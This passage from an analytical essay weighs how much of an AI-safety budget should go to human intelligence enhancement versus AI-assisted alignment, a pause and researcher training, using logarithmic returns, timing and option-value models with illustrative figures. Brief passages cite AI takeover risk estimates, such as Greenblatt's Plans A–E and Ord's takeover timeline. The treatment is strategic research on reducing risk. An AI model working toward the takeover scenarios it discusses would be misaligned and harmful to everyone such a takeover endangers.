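The share that enhancement justifies depends on how quickly returns to spending fall. Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that when people have little idea how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of total spending. Suppose a problem is equally likely to need $10 million, $100 million, $1 billion or $10 billion. Each tenfold increase in spending then solves it in another quarter of cases, so the second $10 million adds far less to the chance of success than the first. Mongeon, Brodeur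 and colleagues (2016) give some evidence in *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns* that returns to research money fall, though not that they fall in exactly this way.

With logarithmic returns the rule has a simple solution. Give each line a weight:

weight = probability that the line matters × gain in its chance of success per log-unit of spending

A log-unit means multiplying spending by about 2.7. If a line has weight *w* and already receives *x* dollars, the next dollar adds *w*/*x*. This is equal across all the lines only when spending is proportional to weight, so:

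a line's share of the budget = its weight ÷ the sum of all the weights

Suppose a safety budget funds both enhancement and AI-assisted alignment, with illustrative numbers for each. Enhancement matters if AI-assisted alignment fails and thirty years remain, which had a probability of 0.075 in the earlier example. Each log-unit of spending on enhancement adds 0.05 to its chance of success. AI-assisted alignment matters with probability 0.60, and each log-unit of spending adds 0.03 to its chance of success.

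| Chance that enhancement matters | Weight of enhancement | Weight of AI-assisted alignment | Enhancement's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.075 | 0.075 × 0.05 = 0.00375 | 0.60 × 0.03 = 0.018 | 17% |
| 0.01 | 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 | 0.60 × 0.03 = 0.018 | 3% |

In the first row, enhancement gets about $17 million of a $100 million budget. With that split, another million dollars spent on either enhancement or AI-assisted alignment would raise the chance of a good outcome by about 0.02 percentage points. With an even split, another million would raise that chance almost five times as much if spent on AI-assisted alignment as it would if spent on enhancement.

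The shares apply to everyone's combined spending, so two people who agree that enhancement should get only a small part of the total can still give a small funder opposite advice. Suppose other people already spend $100 million on AI-assisted alignment and $4 million on enhancement, and a new funder has $10 million. If enhancement should get 17% of the resulting $114 million, or about $19.4 million, the new funder should give it all $10 million. If it should get 3%, or about $3.4 million, it already has enough and the new funder should give it nothing.

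Benson-Tilsen thinks most donors never look at how resources are divided overall. In the *FAQ* he argues that people who correctly believe one field is more important than another tend to put everything into it, and nobody checks how this affects the other field. He asks whether a reader would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety, the 300th working on AI regulation or the 3rd working on speeding up enhancement. With logarithmic returns, the 3rd person adds as much as the 3,000th even if enhancement is weighted only a thousandth as heavily as AI safety.

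This is a good argument if the count is right, but the count may be too low. Thousands of scientists already work on stem cells, fertility and human genetics, and much of their work would help enhancement. If 300 of them do work that an enhancement programme would otherwise have to pay for, the newcomer is the 303rd person, and enhancement needs about a tenth of AI safety's weight to break even.

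The 17% share is less precise than it looks, even for someone who accepts every input, because it depends on the assumption of logarithmic returns. Cotton-Barratt warns that the logarithm does "quite a bit of work" in his models too. At equal spending, the next dollar for AI-assisted alignment is worth 4.8 times as much as the next dollar for enhancement. If the value of the next dollar falls only with the square root of spending, enhancement's share drops to 4%. If it falls with the square of spending, the share rises to 31%.

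### What the money changes

The figure of 0.05 needs more scrutiny than the others because it depends on an unstated assumption about what a grant to enhancement achieves. Fertility companies and ordinary geneticists will keep developing the methods without the grant, so it mainly makes enhancement arrive sooner.

Suppose that multiplying the spending by 2.7 means completion in 30 years instead of 33, and suppose for the moment that enhanced researchers solve alignment as soon as they start. The extra money then makes a difference only if superhuman AI arrives between years 30 and 33. If it arrives earlier, the researchers are too late even with the money, and if it arrives later, they are in time without it.

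Benson-Tilsen (2022), in *The benefit of intervening sooner*, gives the rule of thumb that finishing a plan *n* years sooner reduces the risk by about *f* × *n*, where *f* is the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe around the date when the plan would finish. If superhuman AI has a 3% chance of arriving in each year after the thirtieth, the chance that it arrives in years 31 to 33 is 1 − 0.97<sup>3</sup>, or 8.7%. If enhanced people can solve alignment in a third of cases, the gain is 0.029 instead of 0.05.

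| Years saved per log-unit | Gain in the chance of success | Enhancement's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 4% |
| 3 | 0.029 | 11% |
| 10 | 0.088 | 27% |

To justify the original 0.05, a log-unit of spending would have to save more than five years. That is hardly possible if the method would be ready by 2034 without extra money, because the children would still have to grow up. It is possible if the science would otherwise take until 2045. The argument for a large share therefore depends partly on the biology being slow and on money being able to speed it up. Saving even three years is ambitious. If each year saved costs $50 million, as the gene-editing founder guessed for eggs from stem cells, three years would cost $150 million, roughly the increase needed to multiply a $90 million field's spending by 2.7, or one log-unit.

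Enhanced researchers would need time to solve alignment. In Benson-Tilsen's 2022 model, they take 20 years to grow up, then work through ten sequential stages of research that take two years each on average. The next table applies those ten stages to researchers who start in year 33 or year 30 and gives the chance that they finish in time, assuming they can solve the problem at all.

| Superhuman AI arrives after | Start in year 33 | Start in year 30 |
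|---|---|---|
| 32 years | 0% | 0% |
| 40 years | 0.3% | 3% |
| 50 years | 35% | 54% |
| 60 years | 86% | 93% |

Three extra years now make no difference in the worlds where they seemed decisive. They help most in worlds that last about fifty years, where the researchers would otherwise run out of time with the work nearly done. Earlier arrival therefore has some value in long worlds too. But fewer worlds last that long, so the overall gain falls from 0.029 to 0.016, and enhancement's share of the safety budget falls from 11% to 6%.

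Benson-Tilsen's own results appear more favorable than this estimate. With a 5% chance of catastrophe every year, he finds that having an enhancement method in 5 years rather than 10 reduces the risk by 2.3 percentage points. However, he assumes that catastrophe is certain without enhancement and that enhanced people would almost certainly solve alignment within 50 years, and he tells readers to scale the result down if they disagree. Multiplying it by a 40% chance that the main plan fails and a one-in-three chance that enhanced people succeed gives a reduction of 0.3 percentage points for having the method five years sooner, which is close to the estimate above. In *New cause area* (2026), an appeal to donors, he calls some of the model's background assumptions "rather questionable".

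Enhanced people might also reduce the risk before they solve alignment. The *FAQ* suggests that they could work out how to maintain a ban on AI, or develop the next generation of enhancement. Benson-Tilsen also argues that a richer and healthier society would have more capacity to monitor AI research and negotiate treaties, and that universal access to enhancement would help the majority who don't want dangerous AI restrain the minority who build it. Any of these could save a world in which superhuman AI would otherwise have arrived in year 40, but he doesn't estimate how likely they are. Many of the other benefits, such as better medicine, would be good reasons for a health ministry to fund enhancement, but an AI safety budget should count only their effect on AI safety.

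### When to spend it

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord considers how the value of work depends on when it is done. He gives one main reason to wait, which he calls nearsightedness. People see distant problems badly, so early research may address the wrong risk, use the wrong approach or repeat work others would have done anyway. He thinks specific research done decades early could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

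Work helps more the sooner it happens if it changes a field's direction, makes people or organisations more capable, or brings in more money and people. Ord thinks work that brings in money and people could be worth ten times as much if done early. Starting early also helps projects with "serial depth", whose stages can't overlap, like the storeys of a skyscraper.

Ord was least sure about serial depth, because the examples he knew from business needed a head start of only a couple of years. Enhancement needs a much longer one, since a researcher who is 24 in 2050 must be conceived around 2025, and later spending cannot change that. But nearsightedness also applies, because nobody knows which laboratory method will work. Together these considerations favour spending early on finding out which method is best and on training people who could develop it, rather than funding a large programme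 built around one method.

Cotton-Barratt compared work on early AI, arriving within twenty years of 2015, with work on late AI, arriving in the fifty years after that. In his model, the value of a little extra work on a scenario is the scenario's probability, times how well people can see what it needs, divided by the total work it will ever receive. He collected estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The median researcher thought early AI was only 0.22 times as likely as late AI, but that present work would be 1.5 times as relevant to it and that late AI would receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so work on early AI was about three times as valuable. In a second model, where present work attracts more work later, work on late AI was about 1.5 times as valuable. He concluded that both deserved attention.

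Enhancement helps only in the late scenario, which has become much less likely since 2015. Somebody who now thinks early AI is three times as likely as late AI would replace 0.22 with 3 in the first model, which would then favour early work by 45 to 1. That ratio is too high, because early scenarios now get far more attention than they did, but it is a strong reason to be careful with thirty-year projects.

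One part of this argument doesn't apply to enhancement. Late scenarios score badly partly because people will have decades to work on them, so a present donor's contribution is a small part of the total. That is true of ordinary alignment research, but a genetic programme that begins in 2040 can't produce researchers by 2056, so people have to start one soon if the hedge is to exist by then.

Ord has since argued against planning around any single date. In *Broad Timelines*, from March 2026, he gives a median of 2038 for AI powerful enough to take over the world, with an 80% chance that it arrives between 3 and 100 years from now. He thinks people in AI safety probably undervalue work that takes five years or more. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and on his forecast it loses only a fifth of its expected value to the risk of coming too late. A smooth curve through his figures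 would leave roughly a 30% chance of having thirty years, so enhancement would lose about 70%. It would have to be more than three times as good as a quick project to make up for that. (The 0.075 in the formula already includes this loss, and a funder shouldn't subtract it twice.)

### A small programme now and a large one after a pause

A funder doesn't have to decide today whether to fund enhancement in full. Option value is the value of keeping a course of action open until more is known, and here the most important unknown is whether governments will agree to a long pause.

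Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance of a pause in AI development within five years. A small programme to identify which enhancement methods could work costs $10 million. A full programme costs another $500 million and helps only if there is a pause. If the pause comes, funding both programmes now reduces the risk by 10 percentage points, running the small programme first reduces it by 9, and doing nothing until the pause reduces it by 6, because a later start leaves less time.

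| Policy | Expected cost | Expected reduction in risk | Cost per percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for everything now | $510 million | 1.0 point | $510 million |
| Small programme now, full programme if there is a pause | $60 million | 0.9 point | $67 million |
| Nothing until there is a pause | $50 million | 0.6 point | $83 million |

The small programme is the best purchase in the table. It costs $10 million more than waiting and adds 0.3 points, or $33 million per point. Funding everything immediately costs another $450 million and adds only 0.1 points more.

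The small programme can also save money by showing that no method will work. If this happens half the time, the funder avoids paying for a full programme in those cases, and the expected cost of the staged policy falls from $60 million to $35 million. Businesses value research in a similar way. *Examination of the behavior of R&D returns using a power law*, by Casault, Groen and Linton, describes the use of "real option" models, which adapt the mathematics of financial options, to set funding for projects with large uncertainties that change over time.

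Two things would weaken the case for the small programme. Private companies might run the same experiments anyway, in which case the $10 million would buy nothing. A pause is also an imperfect signal to spend the $500 million, because the agreement between governments could collapse ten years later, after the funder had spent the money.

In the meantime, the $500 million could sit in a flexible reserve that would pay for enhancement if a pause came and for last-minute safety work if AI came first. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a funder who holds money back for a "fire alarm", a clear sign that AGI is about to arrive. With the paper's inputs, a six-month warning in which the funder spends a tenth of its money improves the result by 36% over having no warning.

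A funder who is serious about the second stage should also keep the reserve for it in something other than AI shares. The technology news site TNW reports an estimate that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees hold about $370 billion in philanthropic assets, which could produce $37 billion a year for all causes. Much of that wealth depends on the value of AI companies, and a long ban on better AI would probably make those companies worth far less. Donors could then lose their money just when it was needed for enhancement.

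### Rival uses of the money

So far this section has compared enhancement with only one alternative. A funder worried that AI-assisted alignment might fail could also try to secure a pause in AI development or train more ordinary researchers, and both would help sooner than enhancement would.

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, gives estimates that suggest how much a pause might be worth. Each plan assumes a different level of political will. Under Plan A, strong international cooperation allows ten years of safety work and slow, controlled development of AI, and he puts the risk of AI takeover at 7%. Under Plan E, almost nobody makes a serious effort, and the risk is 75%. A campaign that made Plan A one percentage point more likely and Plan E one point less likely would reduce the total risk by 0.68 of a point. In the first example above, multiplying the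 enhancement budget by 2.7 reduced the total risk by only 0.375 of a point. Greenblatt would aim most effort at Plans C and D. In Plan C, a leading AI company uses a lead of two to nine months to work on safety. In Plan D, the company makes little commitment to safety, and a small team inside it does what it can with limited computing power.

Even his most cooperative plan lasts only ten years. That would greatly help AI-assisted alignment and ordinary researchers, whom a funder can train in a few years, but it would not help a programme that starts with embryos.

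Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, also favours work that pays off sooner. It argues that efforts to prevent AI takeover achieve most if AI research becomes fully automated in 2 to 10 years. On its account, donors should aim at the later part of that range, because it takes time to start organisations and train people who can use large sums well. This supports training researchers now, and the period donors should target comes two decades before the first enhanced researcher.

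The next table adds both rivals to the formula. Their inputs are again illustrative, and enhancement's gain is the 0.029 from saving three years.

| Line of work | Chance that it matters | Gain per log-unit | Weight | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted alignment | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.0180 | 50% |
| Securing a pause | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.0120 | 33% |
| Training ordinary researchers | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.0040 | 11% |
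| Enhancement | 0.075 | 0.029 | 0.0022 | 6% |

If enhanced researchers also need an average of twenty years to finish their work, enhancement's share is a little over 3%.

A share of 3% to 6% would still be more than enhancement gets now. According to Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2025. Three percent of that is about $10 million and 6% is about $21 million, while the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to spend $2 million to $4 million on its enhancement round. Company money narrows the gap somewhat.

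### Why a pause makes enhancement more valuable

The table treats the four lines as separate, but enhancement and a pause are complements, meaning that each is worth more when the other is present. An earlier example supposed that people solve alignment in 30% of long halts without enhancement and in 65% with it. Adding some equally invented figures for a future without a halt gives the chance of success once AI-assisted alignment has failed:

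| | No enhancement programme | Enhancement programme |
|---|---|---|
| No long pause | 5% | 6% |
| Long pause | 30% | 65% |

Enhancement adds 1 percentage point without a pause and 35 with one. A pause adds 25 points without enhancement and 59 with it.

Enhancement is worth almost nothing without a pause, so evidence that a pause is becoming likelier should lead a funder to spend more on enhancement. A good enhancement programme also strengthens the case for a pause. But a pause is still worth a great deal without enhancement, so someone who can fund only one should fund the pause. Yudkowsky and Soares also put a halt first, but in *Why would making humans smarter help?* they call enhancement "highly leveraged" and want much more investment in it.

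Cook and Corlouer found something similar in their model, which divides safety spending into research and influence over how AI develops. When neither can easily replace the other, the funder has to spend quickly on the scarcer one, which was influence with their inputs. The enhancement plan needs both the biology and a long pause in AI development, and the pause is scarcer because laboratories are already working on the biology while no government has agreed to stop AI.

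### The case for almost nothing

Someone who expects superhuman AI within a few years and sees little chance of a decades-long pause might put the chance that enhancement matters at 0.01. If grants also save only one year, the gain per log-unit is 0.01, and enhancement's weight is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Even if the budget is split only between enhancement and AI-assisted alignment, enhancement's share is then about half a percent. With a share that small, a general safety funder has little reason to employ someone who understands stem cells.

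There are further reasons to choose a low share. Forethought estimates that the future is worth 55% to 90% more if AI research becomes fully automated by 2035 than if this takes until 2045, mainly because it expects authoritarian countries to have more influence later. If that is right, saving a world with long timelines, which enhancement depends on, achieves less than saving one with medium timelines. This is a debatable judgement about world politics twenty years ahead, but it could reduce enhancement's weight by almost half. Enhanced people might also speed up AI research, which the formula doesn't include.

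Enhancement could also harm the safety budget's other lines. Effective altruists, who try to give where it does the most good, fund much of AI safety. When Benson-Tilsen asked them to support human intelligence amplification, one commenter replied that discussing any form of eugenics "severely risks our reputation and credibility". Benson-Tilsen answered that parents would make the choices and that he opposes eugenic policies. Another commenter pointed out that he wouldn't control how society used the technology.

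If an association with enhancement made campaigners for a pause less persuasive, as if they had lost a tenth of their budget, then by the formula and weights above it would cancel more than half of what enhancement gains from a log-unit of spending. A loss of a sixth would cancel all of it. The danger is greatest for organisations that both campaign for a pause and promote enhancement. Separate organisations with separate donors would reduce it, though journalists would probably notice if the same few people ran both.

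### The case for a large share

Benson-Tilsen disagrees with nearly every assumption in the case for spending almost nothing on enhancement. He spent about a decade on alignment research, much of it at MIRI, and concluded that the problem is so hard that more money for it currently does almost no good. In the *FAQ* he borrows the principle "play to your outs" from card games. A player who is losing badly should play as if the few cards that could still win the game are going to come, rather than make safe moves that only delay defeat. If superhuman AI arrives in five years and alignment is as hard as he thinks, almost nothing will help, so he would rather prepare for futures in which something could.

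He adds that speeding up the work matters even to someone pessimistic about timing. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, finishing a successful plan in 40 years instead of 50 reduces the risk by about 1 percentage point. If the yearly chance is 5%, it reduces the risk by about 5 points. These figures assume that the plan works and that nothing else would have, but reducing extinction risk by even one percentage point is an enormous benefit for the price of a biology programme.

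In his longer forecast, the chance that the main plan fails with thirty years left was 0.30. Suppose that grants to enhancement save ten years, and that money for ordinary and AI-assisted alignment research does only a sixth as much good as in the table of rivals. Suppose also that the weight for securing a pause is twice as high, since he calls a pause the top priority. Enhancement should then get about half of the whole budget.

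Most of that depends on the forecast. Changing it from 0.30 back to 0.075 while keeping his other assumptions reduces enhancement's share to 19%. Keeping his forecast but assuming alignment research works as well as it did in the table gives 36%. His pessimism about alignment is respectable, and many researchers share it. The forecast is harder to accept after the progress of 2026, and a funder who rejects it but agrees with him about alignment would do better to put most of the money into securing a pause.
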